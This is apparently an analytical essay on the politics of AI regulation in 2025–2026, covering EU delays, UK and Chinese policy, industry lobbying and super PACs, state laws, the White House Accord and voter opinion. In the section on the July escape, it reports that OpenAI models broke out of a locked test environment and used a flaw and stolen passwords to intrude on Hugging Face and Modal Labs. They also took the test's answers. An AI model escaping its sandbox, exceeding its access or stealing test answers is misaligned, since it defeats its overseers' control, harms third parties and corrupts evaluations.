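The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun six days later. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

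The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards for complying with the law were late and some member states had not appointed anyone to enforce it. It also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses that it feared were falling behind. Both reasons may be sincere, but if the standards are ready in 2027 and the EU delays again, the economic reason will look stronger.

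With the delay, the EU relaxed the rules that would have cost its own economy most, since thousands of European firms make or use high-risk systems. The delay did not cover the duties on the largest general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. That might show that the EU puts serious dangers first, but most frontier companies are American, so European industry bears little of the expense of those duties.

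The Omnibus also made the AI Act stricter in one way, by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of people. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It may protect many people, but hardly any legitimate European business depends on such apps, so it is weak evidence of how much growth the EU would give up for safety.

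### Britain postpones its bill

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but it delayed the bill once in office. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025, in *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration*, that ministers feared regulation could make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Lancieri and colleagues describe the same fear. Britain has particular reason for it because its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner that could expand elsewhere.

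Meanwhile the government sought investment. In January 2025 it accepted proposals to speed up planning permission and power connections for data centres in "AI growth zones". That September, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. Nobody knows how much of that a safety law would have deterred, because investment in data centres also depends on land, electricity and customers, and a law covering a handful of developers would not have affected most data centres.

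Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, employs technical experts who test frontier models for dangerous abilities. It depends on companies agreeing to give access and has no legal power to stop a release, so investors have little reason to object to it. The institute has given British officials an unusually good understanding of the risks, but if they concluded that a model was dangerous, the government would still need a new law or some other power to keep it off the market.

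### China regulates and subsidises

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must register it and pass a security assessment if the chatbot could influence public opinion. The chatbot's output must respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

China's pre-release controls are stricter than those most American companies face, yet Chinese AI has grown quickly. This is evidence against the idea that any licensing system will ruin an industry. But the Chinese government also softened its rules after publishing a tougher draft in April 2023, and it exempted research and other AI that the public can't use. A company can therefore train a very capable model without going through the public-release checks. A rule to pace AI development would have to cover that training.

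Beijing also funds growth through a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (around $8 billion), set up in early 2025, and under its "AI Plus" policy it aims to get AI into 70% of several important sectors by 2027. Chinese companies are less able than American ones to threaten to leave, because the state influences their financing, licences and managers.

China has accepted real losses to maintain political control. Lancieri and colleagues point out that Google and Meta left the country rather than comply with its censorship. But their departure also left more room for Chinese competitors. The censorship rules show that Beijing can constrain its companies when it wants to, but they are weak evidence that it would slow those companies down to prevent a catastrophe.

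### South Korea and the limits of a smaller market

South Korea has no frontier company by Sexton's count of frontier models, but it depends heavily on the AI boom because it makes memory chips. Its main share index fell 5.3% during the November sell-off. So an American safety rule could cost Koreans money even though their government had no say in it.

South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, aims to promote AI and build trust in it. It requires safety measures for very large models and checks on systems that could seriously affect people's lives. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that earns billions could ignore such a fine, although it might comply to protect its reputation. The government also wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers.

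A bigger fine might not achieve much more. If South Korea demanded expensive changes, a foreign developer could withhold its best model from Korean users and lose only a small part of its sales. The developer would have more reason to comply if a larger group of countries made the demand together.

### Whether safety rules can help growth

Many supporters of regulation argue that safety and growth do not conflict, because the economy gains from AI mainly when people use it, and people and businesses will use it more if they trust it. AI use has plenty of room to grow, since Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use it lightly or not at all.

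There is little evidence that distrust holds back AI adoption. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, and only 46% were willing to trust it, but 66% already used it regularly, so many people use AI without trusting it. Hospitals and banks may be more cautious than people who use a chatbot for everyday tasks, because they have to answer for their mistakes.

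Clear rules can also save companies money. Meta and Apple delayed some AI products in Europe and blamed legal uncertainty, and complying with one set of rules costs less than complying with ten. The EU's late changes may have left firms that had already paid to prepare for August 2026 with both the compliance costs and the uncertainty.

The market crash in November may give supporters a better argument. Voters had grown wary of AI with hardly any federal law to reassure them, and investors lost large sums when they feared those voters would stop construction. A government that addressed public worries earlier might have protected the boom. But many of the voters were angry about their electricity bills, and a law requiring companies to test models for bioweapons risk would not have lowered those bills.

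## How AI companies influence governments

A rule that slows AI down would cost a few companies a great deal, while its benefits would be spread thinly over everyone. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the few tend to win such contests, even when the many have more at stake in total. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and be worth $60 to each of 340 million Americans (the numbers are invented). The public would gain $20.4 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the rule would be worth having. But a company facing a $2 billion loss would gladly spend $20 million on lobbyists, while hardly anyone would study a bill for $60, especially since they would get the money anyway if other people campaigned. Five companies can also quickly see if one of them isn't paying its share of the lobbying bill.

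The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation as well as fight it. Companies, he wrote, use the state to win subsidies, keep out newcomers and hold back competing products. His evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railways faced less competition from trucks. The term "regulatory capture" now describes cases where rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to control.

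An AI safety rule could favor large companies if complying with it costs every company about the same. A hypothetical cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $500 million. The larger company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

### Lobbyists and officials

Companies that lobby the US federal government must disclose their lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a watchdog's review of the filings. They have spent $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026.

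The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Over the same period, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. The first-half figures come from a *Financial Times* report cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

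All these sums are tiny compared with what is at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spend $7.5 million a quarter on lobbying, about one dollar for every $28,000 that goes into American data centres. The disclosures leave out advertising and gifts to research institutes, so total spending on influence is larger. Lobbying budgets may also be small because they mainly pay for meetings and expertise, and there are only so many officials to meet.

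People also move between AI companies and governments. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the Trump White House on AI, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, came from the AI company Scale AI. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic. In Britain, Rishi Sunak, who founded the country's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. Governments need people who understand the technology, and most of those people work for the companies. But someone who hopes to return to an industry has a reason not to anger the companies in it.

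David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, opposed an executive order under which companies would voluntarily let the government review new models. According to a comment quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sacks delayed the order, but Trump signed practically the same document in June 2026.

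### Super PACs on both sides

Spending on elections is much larger than spending on lobbying. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it acts independently of the candidates. The largest super PAC focused on AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

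Its funding closely fits Olson's argument. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to federal filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). More than 99% of that came from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, had given $12.5 million each.

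A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave $20 million to an affiliated non-profit, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), though Sledge notes that the company has barred spending its money on elections.

Published totals vary because they count different things. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) puts gifts from AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million, including gifts to groups that don't have to name their donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. One super PAC, Leading the Future, had just over $20 million left after the elections. *Leading the Future AI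 Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the group had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

More than a quarter of the $79 million was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge, working from federal records, puts the total at $21.3 million.) Bores finished second in the June primary.

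After that, the super PACs spent much more cautiously. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future concentrated on safe seats.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

Leading the Future mostly wanted to discourage state lawmakers, because Congress had passed almost nothing that worried AI companies. California acted first, when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic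 decided after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered expensive models regardless of their use and ignored cheaper ones that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a replacement, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The new law kept rules on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, with fines of up to $1 million, but dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement.

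New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. In both states, the industry failed to prevent a law, but the final law was weaker than the earlier version.

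Its larger goal was pre-emption, a federal measure that blocks or overrides state laws. There is a reasonable case for it, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty, and a strict federal law could protect people in every state. But if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, developers would face no rules.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, inside a budget bill | The House passed it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
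| Late 2025 | A similar clause for the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order to sue states over AI laws and withhold some federal funds | In force, but an order cannot repeal a state law |
| 2026 | A national policy framework from the White House | A proposal to Congress |
| September 2026 | A Senate draft that would override state AI laws | No agreement before the election |

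The last of these offered the most in return. It would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Meanwhile, the states have kept legislating, but they now concentrate on chatbots and automated decisions, which have less to do with catastrophic risk (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

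### Whether the money changed anything

Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, and that the AI industry's gifts to Trump after the 2024 election brought clear returns. The gifts' effect is hard to establish, however, because the Republican platform had promised in July 2024, months before they were made, to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump would probably have repealed it without them.

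The Bores race is also hard to interpret. Bores lost after Leading the Future spent millions attacking him, but his supporters spent nearly twice as much, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future's aim was to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, it failed. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores thought so much spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

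The Senate's 99–1 vote against pre-empting state AI laws is evidence that money doesn't decide everything, because pre-emption was the top priority for much of the industry. The changes to the California and New York laws suggest that lobbying does have influence, since companies lobbied hard and the laws became weaker. But Governors Newsom and Hochul also heard from academics and members of Congress, and both had their own worries about driving business away, so nobody can say how much of the change the lobbying caused.

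Political donations seem to buy access to officials. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members. When the offices learned that those members were campaign donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend. The experiment does not show that such meetings change votes.

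The most important effect of political spending would be to scare legislators into dropping bills, but this is also the hardest effect to observe. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million on Bores might quietly drop a bill, leaving no vote to study. Lasher's victory suggests that such fear has limits, at least in Manhattan.

### The escape in July and the employees' petition

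In the summer of 2026, several of the largest AI companies began asking for limits on themselves. Until then, the industry had seemed to follow a familiar pattern, in which most companies resisted rules and a minority asked for mild ones.

According to Axios, OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, found a previously unknown flaw during a cybersecurity test and used it to reach the open internet. They then used stolen passwords and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they took the answers to the test. Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion by itself, and had already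 reported it to the police when OpenAI worked out, days later, that its models were responsible.

OpenAI shut the prototype down. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training.

A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signatures soon passed 1,200. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" AI development once AI systems do much of it themselves, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They mainly feared that recursive self-improvement would outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. If that happened, governments would need a way to slow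 every company at once and check that it had worked, and the signatories thought no such way existed.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects objections to the insiders' open letter. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". Others saw the letter as an attempt by large companies to shut out competitors. The industry was also divided. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Days earlier, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft had backed another open letter, which presented openly available models as the way to make AI safe.

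Nolan reports that over the previous two months, the administration had restricted and selectively released frontier models with few rules or explanations. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government was already limiting AI at its own discretion, and the signatories wanted it to help build a more predictable system.

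### The September call for a slowdown

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing that current models were an excellent subject for study and that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. In 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause, he had thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

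The first of his three steps was for each company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including access to how it trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third was to try to bring in authoritarian governments.

Dario Amodei's rivals responded to his essay within hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also accepted that safety work would slow his company down and said the delay was worth it.

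The second step raises a problem under competition law. American antitrust rules generally forbid rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to train weaker models could look like a cartel agreement. Amodei therefore wanted the government to give the companies legal protection. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before it worked on safety (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). He was right about a company's own precautions, but a common limit depends on each company accepting it because the others do.

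Sacks rejected this. Late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". His challenge makes sense if each company is free to stop, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a refusal to go first is weak evidence about their sincerity. Two days later Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

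### The White House Accord and the blocked bill

On the morning of 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He then had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies. In the evening he published the White House Accord, a one-page agreement he had signed with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI.

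The accord provides for four layers of control. Each company is to have strong internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. Internal auditors review those controls, an independent external auditor assesses whether they work, and a board committee considers both sets of findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies were already doing some of this.

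The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and when reporters asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Under the text, the four steps could become law "over time". Amodei had asked for a limit on how fast companies may make their models more capable, but the accord does not include one. He signed it and called it a start, while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

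The Senate had a chance to do more on the same day. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked it to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) sets out the terms:

- The board would write enforceable technical standards and security rules for AI developers.
- Frontier companies would give it access to new models at least 45 days before release.
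- They would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

A company that already spent two months testing its models could have met the 45-day rule without delaying anything, so the rule was a much smaller request than pacing.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the "patchwork" of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. His objection doesn't show how a majority would have voted. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, called that day for mandatory testing of frontier models.

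Cruz had been negotiating his own bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their talks had stalled by that morning, and both said there would be no committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised to "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation.

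### October and November

The administration then changed its position slightly. The *Washington Examiner* reported that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House saw AI safety mainly as a security matter.

Unlike the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to answer questions. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and, by its own account, from people at other AI companies. But the FTC is investigating whether companies deceived customers or treated them unfairly, so a company that was honest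 about a dangerous model might have little to fear. It is also hard to tell how much the FTC was acting out of concern for safety and how much it was targeting a company the administration already disliked.

In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that by 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Despite the considerable change in his tone since September, the companies' legal obligations had hardly changed.

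### Why the companies asked for limits

The simplest explanation is that the companies were frightened. They did accept some losses. OpenAI paused training in July, postponed selling shares to the public, and halted the release of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. More than a thousand employees also signed a statement that could reduce the value of their own shares. The day after halting the release, however, OpenAI announced a long list of more autonomous products, and *The New York Times* revealed that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the July escape. A company can be frightened and still act carelessly, particularly when it thinks its rivals won't wait.

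Self-interest could also have led companies to ask for a shared limit. If rivals agree to slow down together, each saves money on research and none loses its place. In Gan's model of a takeoff, the slower common rule is the one that serves the companies' joint interest. A request for a shared limit is therefore consistent with both concern about safety and an attempt to form a cartel.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, suspected something closer to a cartel, objecting that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the limits for everyone under an antitrust waiver. Gomez competes with those labs, so he has an interest in the matter, but he could still be right. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process, which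 start-ups would find much harder.

How much harder depends on the details. The plans that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman published in the summer all target the small group of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and Cohere has none of the seven frontier models that Sexton counted. Amodei's proposed regulator could block releases from its first day. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body overseen by the government, with reviews that are voluntary at first. Companies could capture that body more easily than Amodei's regulator, because they would be funding it. Gomez's complaint is about who writes the limits, and a government could address most of it by having officials or independent scientists write them.

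The pending share offerings are harder to interpret. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Companies have to disclose serious risks before they sell shares, and investors can sue if they don't, so the warning would be there whether or not anyone at Anthropic was worried. It may also make the product sound impressive. But investors pay for growth, so a public campaign for slower progress is unlikely to raise the share price. OpenAI gave up its offering for the year, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

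Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves when it would cost their shareholders money. Even if every chief executive was sincere in September, new shareholders could make it harder for them to stay that way.

### Why the government said no

Companies that disliked limits had a lot of influence. Meta spent more on lobbying in one quarter than Anthropic did in half a year, and a general slowdown would hurt Nvidia's sales. OpenAI was on both sides, since it had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* while its president was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Officials could therefore have found support within the industry for whichever position they preferred.

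Their influence may not have been necessary, though, because Trump had his own reasons to refuse. He spoke of "unbelievable growth" and of a race with China in which there is no second place. On the day of the accord, he said of cooperating with Beijing, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Since Trump and the donors wanted the same outcome, the outcome alone can't show which of them decided it.

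The simple version of capture, in which an industry gets the rules it asks for, explains these events poorly, because the best-known AI companies asked for limits and for antitrust cover and got neither. Olson's version explains them better if the industry is treated as several small groups with different interests. American law-making then favours whichever group wants no new law, because a law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, while one senator was enough to stop Warner's request. The same obstacles have also hindered opponents of regulation. Trump, Cruz and Leading the Future all wanted Congress to override the states' AI laws, but when the Senate talks stalled in September, the laws in California and New York were still in place.

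## Voters, elections and disasters that have not happened

Voters could outweigh donors if enough of them rewarded politicians for making AI safe. But a politician who prevents a disaster has very little evidence of it to show voters. For example, a safety measure might cost $1 billion a year and remove a 5% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident (these numbers are invented). It would prevent an average of $5 billion in damage a year, which is well worth the cost. Over a four-year term, there is an 81% chance that no accident would have happened even without the measure. There is a 19% chance that the measure prevents at least one accident, but in either case voters see only what it cost.

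The next government can gain by cancelling the measure, because it would have $4 billion more to spend over its term and an 81% chance of leaving office before anything went wrong.

### What voters reward after floods and storms

Natural disasters are common enough to show whether voters behave this way. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They added up federal spending in each county over the three years before each election, counting relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then tested whether counties that received more money than usual also gave the president's party more votes than usual, after allowing for the national mood in each election.

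Voters rewarded relief spending. Doubling it raised the vote share of the incumbent president's party by about half a percentage point on average. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

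They suggest several reasons for the voters' response. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while a flood barrier protects everyone behind it, whoever they voted for. Journalists would rather cover a rescue than prevention. Nobody can see the damage a barrier prevents, and it may not prevent any until the president who paid for it has left office. The study measured how people voted, so it can't show which of these reasons matters most.

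All of them apply at least as strongly to AI. Almost every county in the study had suffered some recent weather damage, so voters had experience to draw on, yet they still did not reward prevention. AI has caused no catastrophe for them to learn from, and no economist can tell a minister that a dollar spent on AI safety saves $15.

The comparison with AI safety is weaker in other ways. Preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire services, came to between 53 cents and $1.59 a person over each three-year period, which few voters would notice. They would be more likely to notice a law that held back famous companies. They might reward politicians for it if they were already afraid of AI, but they might also punish them. Voters in the counties were indifferent to preparedness when it cost them almost nothing, and that doesn't show how they would treat a president who slowed the economy.

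### What people say they want

Most Americans agree with nearly any statement in favour of caution about AI. *Maybe Telling Americans They're Useless Eaters Who Must Perish* (Greenwood, 2026) collects several polls from autumn 2026. In a CNN poll in September, seven in ten Americans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a view shared across the political spectrum. In a poll for the Associated Press, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. In NBC's exit poll in November, 57% of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers an October survey in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

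People in Britain give similar answers. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 of them, and 88% thought it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm.

Such statements are easy to agree with because they don't mention giving anything up. A few pollsters have asked people to choose between safety and speed. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of American adults preferred safe development to a rush to be "the first country to get extremely powerful AI". In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether they preferred to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

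Those are large majorities, but neither question mentioned China or specified how much slower growth would be. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would give up $850 a year, roughly 1% of American GDP per person. Many may also assume that somebody else would bear the loss, and people who expect no share of the gains have little reason to mind a delay. In an October survey by Axios and CivicScience that Greenwood cites, most Americans expected AI to speed up economic growth, but most also thought the growth would not bring more jobs.

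### Whether AI decides votes

A politician also needs to know whether anyone will base their vote on the issue, which pollsters call its salience. The answer depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives the first two results in the table below. The others come from Xinhua, from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and from *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

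| Poll of Americans, autumn 2026 | What it asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Pew Research Center | Importance of 16 issues | 11th |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove your vote | 1%, the lowest of the options |
| Poll reported by the BBC | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress | 56% |

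The 1% and the 56% can both be right, because a voter can name several major factors but only one as the most important. In the BBC's poll, more people cited corruption and the cost of living. In the *New York Times* poll, 22% named the economy. These figures suggest most voters would put the economy first if a safety rule threatened to raise prices or cut jobs.

A small group of committed voters can still matter. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety network Public First, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", and Hashim and colleagues compare such voters to people who vote only on guns or abortion. If 0.5% of voters switched from one candidate to the other over AI, the gap between the two would change by one percentage point. That would decide only a very close race, but legislators in such races have to take it seriously.

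### Data centres on the ballot

The clearest votes on AI in November were local contests over data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side that wanted limits won 40 of the 41 contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures in favour of data centres. The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

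These results are stronger evidence than a poll, because most of the measures were binding and a town that bans a data centre gives up the tax revenue from it. They could also slow the industry. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

However, 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio, nine were non-binding, and some responded to a particular project that people nearby already disliked, so they are not a representative sample of the country. But the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily found that Democratic and Republican areas voted similarly, so the opposition isn't confined to one party.

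Preventing catastrophe was probably a minor motive for opposing data centres. Mills reports that voters complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and that people in focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Polls relayed by Xinhua suggest that many people object mainly to the location. Over 40% of American voters opposed new data centres in the country, but over 70% opposed them nearby. About three in ten would therefore accept a data centre elsewhere but not near them, and these voters are not trying to slow AI down.

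Greenwood thinks the votes were about more than the buildings. In Greenwood's view, data centres are the one part of the technology industry that people can see and touch, and voting against them gives people who feel powerless a way to slow the industry down. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard something similar from voters who felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control".

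Even if Greenwood is right, a local ban is a crude safety measure. It blocks data centres that would run existing models for customers as well as those that would train dangerous new ones, and a blocked company can look for another town. A politician could also satisfy these voters by cutting their electricity bills, without doing anything about frontier AI.

### The races for Congress

Democrats won the House and the Senate in the 2026 midterms, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped them, but Hashim thinks AI decided hardly any votes outside local contests.

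Campaign professionals evidently thought the subject was worth spending money on. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. The party's House campaign committee suggested attacking Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers, and a super PAC allied with Trump attacked Democrats over their own links to data centres. These messages were mostly about money and corruption, but one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

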